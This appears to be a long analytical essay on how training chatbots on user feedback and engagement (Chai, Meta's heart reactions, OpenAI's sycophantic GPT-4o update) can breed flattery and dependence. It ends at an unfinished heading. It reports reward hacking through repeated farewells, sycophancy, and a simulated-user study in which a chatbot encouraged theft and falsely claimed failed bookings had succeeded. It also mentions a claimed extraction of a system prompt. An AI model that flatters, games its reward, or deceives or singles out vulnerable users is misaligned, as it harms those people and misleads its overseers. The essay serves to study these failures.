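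In November 2025, Chai began training much larger models with the goal of "increasing user revenue and screentime". It deployed two of them the next month and says revenue and screen time then both rose by 25%. The timeline doesn't define engagement or describe the tests behind these percentages, so they are weaker evidence than the 2023 study. Screen time is a cruder target than the retry label, which at least showed when a user disliked a reply.

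Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has since required Chai and three other companion services to explain their practices. Between July and September 2025, Chai fine-tuned its models on both individual and collective user histories, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Chai told the regulator that it first removed harmful content from this data, then used a "Family Friendly Score" during fine-tuning to penalize toxic replies.

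Chai therefore selects for more than engagement. But according to eSafety, the score measures how many pornographic replies a model produces. A reply that begs the user to stay could still count as family-friendly.

The regulator also asked whether the services told people how long they had been chatting. Character.AI, a larger competitor, notified users under 18 after an hour, while Chai did not report robust guardrails. Some of Chai's bots can message people who are offline and ask them to come back, according to eSafety's app guide, *Chai AI*.

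Chai has changed some of its practices since then. It stopped offering free access in Australia as of March 8, 2026, and told eSafety it had added a system to redirect some harmful prompts. In a press release, Chai (2026) described a classifier that scans live conversations for signs of suicidal thinking, and said its AI should point people toward helplines, professionals, friends or family. This could help someone in crisis, but not someone who has simply stopped seeing friends because the app is easier company.

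### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI's users can press and hold a reply and pick a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and they do this for about 0.1% of its messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, considered several user signals and chose hearts because they are clearly positive, Meta has enough users to collect many of them, and people who left more hearts were more likely to return.

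To check that last point, the researchers compared new users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active between days 8 and 14, adjusting for differences such as how many prompts people had sent on the first day. When a person's share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they stayed were 8% higher. The odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if 40 out of 100 people would otherwise have stayed, 8% higher odds means about 42 would. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds.

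These figures don't show that earning more hearts brings people back. Someone who already enjoys chatbots may give more hearts and also be more likely to return. Even the most successful version in Meta's experiment raised hearts by only 0.028 percentage points, from about 0.1% of replies to 0.128%. If the retention analysis also measured hearts as a share of replies, that increase would correspond to only about 0.02% higher odds of staying. Han and colleagues did not report retention for the versions they trained on hearts.

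### How P[Love] works

Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply will get a heart. They used a million examples from real conversations, each with up to ten earlier turns. Hearts are so rare that a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart, so they chose the examples to make 10% of them have hearts. Given one reply with a heart and one without, P[Love] scores the first higher about 85% of the time.

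P[Love] was much worse at telling true answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style. High-scoring replies were often emotional and empathetic, and many were farewells. It also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

For this reason, Meta trained the chatbot on three reward models at once, including two that scored helpfulness and safety and had learned from expert annotators' judgments. In each training step, the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, the relevant reward model picked the best, and the chatbot's weights were adjusted to favor that choice. Unlike Chai's experiment, which used the winning reply once and left the chatbot unchanged, this process built the preference into the chatbot. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model.

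The researchers made three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the version they called moderate, and 0.3 in the one they called aggressive. They randomly assigned real users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
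| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

This means about 1,000 hearts per million prompts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The researchers put the loss of helpfulness at about 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from comparing pairs of replies and has no natural zero, but helpfulness clearly fell, and it fell further as the weight on hearts rose. Safety violations on Meta's test prompts rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions.

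Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, the conversations where emotional reliance seems most likely to develop. An average across all users could hide a much larger change in how the chatbot treats a few vulnerable users. Researchers later used simulated users to look for such a change.

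Neither Meta nor Chai measured dependence, so the extra hearts could mean that lonely people had a better evening or that they were starting to rely on the chatbot for company. Controlled trials have since measured dependence directly.

### The chatbot that kept saying goodbye

The rise in "bye" is a clear case of reward hacking. People tend to leave a heart when they have finished a conversation and are pleased with it. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to get one. Because goodbyes coincided with hearts, training made the model say "bye" more often, even though the farewell wasn't what made the conversation good. In one conversation with the aggressive version, a user typed gibberish several times and got a cheerful goodbye each time.

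Han and colleagues saw such repeated farewells only in the aggressive version, although "bye" had also become nearly three times as common in the moderate one. They suggested counting the heart reward only when a reply also scored well on helpfulness. The reward would then count for a goodbye to someone who was leaving, but not to someone who had just arrived.

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, such as whether the user needed anything else. This suggests that not every selection loop pushes toward longer conversations. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that their day is going badly, and the baseline asks what is on their mind. Someone worried about dependence might well prefer the reply that scored higher on P[Love], which leaves out that question, says that tough times are temporary, and offers a list of resources.

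The choice of signal therefore matters. Chai's continuation label penalizes whatever comes last in a conversation, while Meta's hearts often come at the end and so favor farewells. A regulator who looked only for chatbots that discourage people from leaving might catch a model trained on Chai's signal but miss one trained on Meta's. A warm chatbot that is quick to say goodbye could still become someone's nightly habit. The paper doesn't report how long people chatted or how often they came back, so it is unknown whether Meta's versions had this effect.

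The experiment's smaller result is also less certain than it looks, because the published margins of error are probably too narrow. Meta randomly assigned users to versions, but the researchers calculated the margins of error as if every prompt were an independent trial. One user may leave many hearts, and if a few more such users happen to land in one group, that group's version will look better than it is.

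The 95% interval for the moderate version runs from 0.7% to 18.7% more hearts, and it would include zero if the margin of error were just 8% wider. If users sent five prompts each, a correlation of about 0.04 between reactions from the same user would be enough to widen it that much. The aggressive version's 28% gain is much more secure, because its margin of error would have to be about three times as wide for the interval to include zero.

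### P[Love] as a review gate

Han and colleagues also proposed using P[Love] to decide which models Meta should release. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, and scored their replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts Meta had seen when it tested those versions on real users. Meta could therefore predict how a candidate would do before anyone used it, and hold back any that would get fewer hearts.

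This review gate can block changes that would reduce dependence. Suppose Meta trains a candidate to stop always siding with users in quarrels with their partners. Users might find it colder and leave fewer hearts, which would count against the candidate even though the change was an improvement. Over many releases, the gate would make it easier for the chatbot to become warmer than to become less warm. OpenAI has found that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, which suggests that this conflict could arise in practice.

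The researchers proposed combining the gate with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because P[Love] would otherwise give too much weight to a positive tone. Those checks would stop a charming but inaccurate model, but they might not stop an accurate, polite one that users find hard to do without, unless one of the checks measured dependence. The researchers didn't report whether Meta adopted the gate.

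*SAGE* (2026) describes another team's system, which improves a chatbot by rewriting its prompt, the written instructions that steer it, without changing its weights. An AI agent studies recent conversations for failures and writes new prompts. Up to three that pass a clinical review by humans go into an A/B test with the current prompt. After about 48 hours, the developers compare how many users came back the next day, and the best prompt becomes the new standard.

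A clinician could reject an instruction to guilt-trip people who try to leave, and no user would see it. But the review happens before anyone has used the prompt, and the test lasts only two days, so neither is likely to reveal a habit that takes weeks to form. Each run of the agent costs about $66 and takes only about an hour, so a longer test would slow the whole process.

### Meta's later account of its AI characters

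In March 2026, Meta published a study of a product closer to Chai's, the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive models, eight of which Meta released after the product's public launch in July 2024. Meta's stated aim was to increase engagement. The team measured engagement by breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters during a week, and depth, roughly how much they used them if they used them at all. The team reported that seven of the eight public models improved engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different models.

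Nie and colleagues trained their main reward model on trained annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. They also built models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. Of these, they used only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, and only as extra scores for choosing training examples. They judged such models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

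One reason was that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid phrases like "have a good night". The researchers compared the resulting flattery to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users also tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and give it for the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favored wordy answers over questions. A third problem was that people reacted at different rates in different types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the type of conversation without evaluating the reply.

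This conclusion is more cautious than the heart study's, but it doesn't show that Meta stopped training on hearts. Meta had already deployed the last of the 15 character models when it published the heart study, and the two papers concern different products.

Nie and colleagues also found that unwanted behavior can persist after the reward is corrected. They removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that emojis could no longer raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the prompts came from earlier conversations that already contained emojis and the chatbot copied the style. Clinginess could presumably persist in the same way, so a company that stopped rewarding it would also have to deal with clingy replies in the old conversations used for training.

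The way developers select conversations for training can also unintentionally skew it toward intimate ones. The team first considered using prompts where the chatbot's replies scored lowest on average, to work on its weaknesses. But replies in long conversations tended to score lower whatever their quality, and this rule picked four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The researchers instead chose prompts where the scores varied most.

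The clearest failure was the twelfth model, released in November 2024. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous model's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. On prompts from internal testers, the rate was 43.7%. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the chatbot had learned to score well on the reward model more than to please its users, and set a rule that such win rates should stay below 65%. The rule is only a rough guide, since the eleventh and fourteenth models reached 66.5% and 68.1% on user prompts and both raised engagement substantially.

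Meta caught this problem because engagement fell. The team also required models to pass a safety review and tracked unnecessary refusals, preachy replies, repeated phrases, emojis and failures to follow instructions, but it did not report any measure of dependence.

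## The April 2025 GPT-4o update

Meta caught its failed character model because engagement fell in a live test. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, to the version that test users had liked best. That version was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

The evidence about what happened varies in strength. OpenAI first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a long post-mortem on May 2. There is little reason to doubt these posts where they admit fault. Willison (2025), a software blogger, called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Much of the other evidence comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). They interviewed more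 than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Families who have sued the company make further allegations.

### Training on users' choices before April

ChatGPT sometimes shows a person two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. In December 2025, Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that a shift toward user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic (*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). According to the full article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, the shift began when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on people's choices between these paired answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. People involved in the training said staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference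 optimization".

OpenAI hasn't published LUPO's details, but the usual way to learn from paired choices is to train a reward model that gives each answer a score, r, and predicts

P(user picks A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the user, and people pick the flattering one 62% of the time. The formula then scores the flattering answer about 0.5 points higher. During reinforcement learning, the model can get this extra reward in every conversation, so a mild preference among users can become a strong tendency in the model unless another reward counteracts it.

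People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on user signals were hardly better at science or reasoning in internal tests. But an anonymous version did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors pick which of two models' answers they prefer. LM Arena measures nearly the same thing that LUPO rewarded, so the result couldn't show whether the answers had improved or had only become more pleasing. Clearer writing would also have won votes without raising science scores.

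Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. But GPT-4o was popular, and engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates. One person said that training on users' preferences had produced a "wow" increase in daily users. Another said that once a model has learned those preferences, you can put that model into the training algorithm and "max out the score", which is roughly how reward hacking starts.

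These accounts are anonymous. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

OpenAI staff worried about emotional reliance before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, OpenAI researchers looked into Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology. Some Replika users later became distraught when the app started charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

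### How OpenAI chose HH

By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, and that the decision was controversial at the time. Researchers had judged their work by how impressive it was, and some asked why it mattered whether people used it.

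For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve its abilities in science and coding and less measurable qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests with some users. A version known internally as HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

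This resembles the earlier illustrative calculation, in which a company keeps whichever of five candidates has the best retention. But OpenAI had also used user feedback to train the update, so user approval influenced HH both as a reward during training and when OpenAI chose among the finished versions. If flattery raised both ratings and return visits, both steps would have favored it. OpenAI hasn't published how much more often people returned to HH than to the other versions, so outsiders can't tell whether its lead was large.

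The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A team member told the Times that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. For dependence, the eagerness may matter more than the flattery that people later mocked, because Chai's continuation label rewarded the same behavior.

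OpenAI launched HH anyway. It later said it had to choose between its testers' subjective concerns and positive results from evaluations and A/B tests, and that it made "the wrong call" when it sided with the users who had liked the model. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality.

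### How the training went wrong

In its post-mortem, OpenAI attributes the fault to a combination of changes. The update included new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. These included the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

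Two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can write a candid reply or a flattering one. In this invented example, the candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and the flattering one scores 0.6. Based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the candid reply scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
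|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The candid reply still scores higher if the company only adds the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or only halves the primary reward. The flattering reply scores higher when the company makes both changes, so an engineer who tested each one separately would have approved both.

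OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish results from retraining the model with one change removed at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Its first post had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The Times similarly reports that OpenAI's teams concluded they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI also found that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

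The system prompt, OpenAI's written instructions to the model, may have added to the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted a system prompt containing an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI first tried to repair the model by changing the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the older model the next day.

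### What each review gate missed

HH did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which used fixed sets of prompts covering math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases tracked it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and models' mirroring of their users, but hadn't made that work part of the release process.

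According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. A simple version asks the model the same question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and counts how often the answer changes to agree with the user. OpenAI had no such test in place when it released HH, but employees told the Times that it was already working on some.

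Expert testing picked up the problem, though accounts differ on how clearly. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal test, which would mean the company had the warning but no process for acting on it.

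Even by OpenAI's account, experienced testers had doubts about the update and executives knew it. The testers had no score to set against the A/B results and could not stop the release themselves. OpenAI describes the hands-on sessions as a way to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests miss, so it makes little sense to overrule the testers because those checks looked good.

The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to people asking about subjects such as suicide or health, and it measured some other faults, such as deception and made-up facts, mainly to track progress. But a model that refuses every request for help with a weapon can still praise someone for quitting their medication. The update put well-meaning users at risk by encouraging them too readily. OpenAI later said that the update had validated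 people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

The last check before release was a small A/B test that measured users' ratings, preferences and behavior. Users liked the version called HH, and this counted heavily in its favor. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kinds of reactions, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would also do well in this test. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the signals to detect sycophancy in enough detail.

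As with Meta's hearts, the averages could have hidden serious effects on a few people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in a test group of 100,000. If a new model doubled that number, the average rating would barely change.

Test users had liked HH, yet complaints began as soon as it was rolled out. Users posted examples of absurd praise, and when one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. One explanation is that people enjoy flattery in a single answer but find it grating after fifty, or once they see that everyone else is getting it too. Another is that the people who complained, whom the Times described as OpenAI's most vocal users, were not typical, and the average user may have continued to like HH.

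If the second explanation is right, OpenAI withdrew HH because its fault was easy to mock. A chatbot that gradually took over users' decisions would have given users less to post about, and OpenAI might not have noticed the problem for months.

### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and said users now had more balanced responses. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

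A rollback is only safe if the earlier version was sound. GG was presumably less sycophantic than HH, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had no routine scores to show how large the difference was or which earlier version had been sound. Rollbacks can also leave most of a slow change in place. In the earlier illustrative calculation, dependence rose by about 1.7 standard deviations over five rounds of selection, and undoing the last round would remove only 0.35 standard deviations.

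In March, the month before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails put the behavior "on our radar". OpenAI's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

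### Crises and lawsuits

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. Families of people who died or became delusional accused the company of putting engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o.

One suit concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager who started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. He began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The Times reported that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

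HH, the withdrawn update, can't explain most of these cases. It was ChatGPT's default model for only a few days, and Raine's conversations about suicide began the month before its release. If GPT-4o's behavior contributed to these cases, the fault was mostly in versions that OpenAI kept. People used GG and its successors for far longer than HH, although HH gets most of the attention.

It is harder to establish whether the chatbot caused the crises. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and some would have had psychotic episodes whatever it told them. The Journal reported that OpenAI and others say it's still unclear how much AI contributed, while some doctors think chatbots that tell vulnerable people what they want to hear may trigger or worsen their illness. Altman came closer to the doctors' view in October 2025, when he said that people in fragile psychiatric situations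 could get worse using a model like GPT-4o.

OpenAI's 0.07% estimate was equivalent to about 560,000 people. The same analysis found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people. These figures indicate how many people could be at risk, but they don't establish the cause, since someone already in a manic state may also be drawn to a chatbot that is available at 4 a.m.

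### OpenAI's promise to block bad behavior

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. It named hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It also committed to blocking a release based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even if the A/B results were good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's concerns about HH could have been enough to stop its release.

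OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Volunteers might catch some faults, but people who sign up to test ChatGPT probably like it more than most. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had adjusted training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. In October 2025 it published baseline results on emotional reliance in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

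OpenAI said in its first post that one of its remedies would be to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This can still select for dependence, because a person can be satisfied for a year with a chatbot that has gradually replaced their friends.

The promise is also hard for outsiders to verify. A company has little reason to announce that it blocked a candidate model, so outsiders mostly learn about the versions that were released. But they can look at what OpenAI did when users objected to a less flattering model.

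### The protest over GPT-5

OpenAI described GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University worked with Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, to compare the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health issues. A lab at MIT also found that GPT-5 had improved significantly in conversations that mimicked mental health crises, but that it still faltered when people said they felt addicted to chatbots.

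Many users hated losing GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. By Sunday, Altman had said OpenAI would bring the model back. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier kinds of technology.

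Affection for GPT-4o was only one reason for the protest. OpenAI had removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning, and some people were angry because this broke their working routines or because they suspected the company of sending their questions to cheaper models. Altman admitted that it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people relied on for work. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how many users relied emotionally on GPT-4o.

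OpenAI had good reasons to give people more notice. But bringing the model back also restored a trait the company had been trying to reduce, partly at the request of the people most attached to that trait.

### Growth targets after the sycophancy crisis

By mid-October 2025, Altman was saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company was preparing to make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers could choose from personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

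That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who had access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

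OpenAI could have met a target like this with faster answers or fewer errors, without making the product harder to leave. The Journal reported that Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product work, wanted better speed and reliability. But a company can't tell from a count of daily users, or from retention, whether people return because the product is better or because they depend on it. Turley also blamed the safer version for the weak connection with users, which would give staff a reason to consider tone when looking for ways to increase growth.

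Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times, as the company had said before, that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. Return visits were also one of the measures on which HH had won.

In December 2025, as Google's Gemini was gaining ground, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. He wrote in a memo that the company's top priority was to improve its models through "better use of user signals", and that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from the engagement it brings.

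He may have been right, since OpenAI had sycophancy tests by then and could have given the signals less weight. But LM Arena is a poor test of that belief, because its visitors had loved GPT-4o too. The memo also called for more personalization, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had found in its post-mortem that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, and some doctors and victims' advocates suspect that personalization worsened some users' mental health problems.

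The Journal also reported that executives overruled employees who wanted to delay that month's release of GPT-5.2 so they could improve it. The report shows executives again choosing to release a model over objections from staff, this time with a rival ahead. But it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because it doesn't say that the employees had found a problem with the model's behavior.

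### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI set February 13, 2026, as the date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. An estimated 100,000 people still used it every day, but more people were probably attached to it. OpenAI had offered it only to paying customers since August 2025, so the estimate could not include free users who missed it.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people setting up their own copies of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software use its models. When Altman appeared on a live podcast that month, a host told him thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Altman said relationships with chatbots were no longer an abstract concept and were something "we got to worry about more".

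Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted in the article, thought a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practice social skills. But she also expected some users to grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a close friend. Grief alone doesn't establish dependence, but the effort some people put into rebuilding GPT-4o suggests that they didn't find other chatbots an adequate substitute.

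The retirement is some evidence in OpenAI's favor, since a company that cared only about engagement would have little reason to drop a model with such devoted users. But OpenAI risked little by then, because far fewer people objected than in August 2025, when it gave way in three days.

### GPT-5.5 Instant and later changes

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone. On May 5, 2026, it replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the main goal was to reduce made-up facts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) also promised a more natural conversational tone and better use of what people had already told it. On June 9, the company began extending these personalization features to free users, but with fewer of their past chats to draw on.

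OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant again on June 24, according to Mirchandani (2026) in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*. Hall, in *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT's most-used model works again, details here*, quotes the company as saying that the model was now "much more fun to talk to", better at understanding the intent behind questions and more useful for shopping. This was the model's second change in style in under two months. The first made its answers easier to read and less prone to long lists.

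Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, noted that many people never change the default model and suggested that the update could help OpenAI keep its customers. This is a journalist's judgment, and OpenAI did not say that keeping customers was its aim. Most of the changes also sound like ordinary improvements.

OpenAI said the model was now better at adapting when a user pushes back on an answer, instead of repeating itself. That could make its answers better or worse. The model should adapt if someone says a recipe won't work because they have no oven, but not if someone insists that a correct sum is wrong. Adapting might please the user in both cases, so a rating wouldn't show whether the model was right to do it. OpenAI would need a test in which the user is sometimes mistaken.

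Later reports on sycophancy are mixed. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reported complaints that ChatGPT flatters people as much as ever, though the writer's own five attempts to elicit flattery contradicted them. Five attempts by one person can't settle the matter. A broader Stanford University study, described in Губайловский's Russian-language article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three got worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

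On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, organizing it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI had released HH even though the version in force in April 2025 already discouraged sycophancy.

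## Simulated users: how feedback training finds the vulnerable few

The averages that Meta and OpenAI relied on could have hidden harm to a few vulnerable users. Testing for such harm on real people could hurt them. Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested for it on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a chatbot on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

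### The training cycle

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, enough that the chatbot never saw the same one twice in training.

In each round, the chatbot talked to a batch of simulated users, played by a model that also rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down (ten of each in a batch of 160), and discarded the rest. They then retrained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the disapproved ones less likely. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies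 collect for free. The researchers repeated the cycle with new simulated users until the ratings stopped rising.

Unlike OpenAI and Meta, the researchers rewarded almost only user approval, so the experiment shows what behavior approval selects for when little else counteracts it.

### What the chatbot learned in four settings

In the first tests, every simulated user gave what the researchers call gameable feedback, meaning the chatbot could get a thumbs-up by harmful means.

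In the therapy setting, users with problems such as gambling, drinking or theft wanted approval for what they were doing. The chatbot learned to encourage them and leave out the consequences. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan "clever" and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

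In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking software returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

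Users in the third setting were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they did it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to omit the risks, and users took the harmful action far more often. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that this setup was unrealistic, since harmful choices don't reliably make people happier with their chatbot.

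The fourth setting involved political questions. The chatbot inferred users' opinions from how they phrased their questions and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views. It was already fairly sycophantic on these questions before training.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, which surprised the researchers because the original chatbot almost always behaved well outside the advice setting and could learn only from replies it produced. But training on only the best and worst sixteenth of conversations lets small differences in tone steer what the chatbot learns. The researchers found the same pattern in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

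### How the chatbot recognized the 2%

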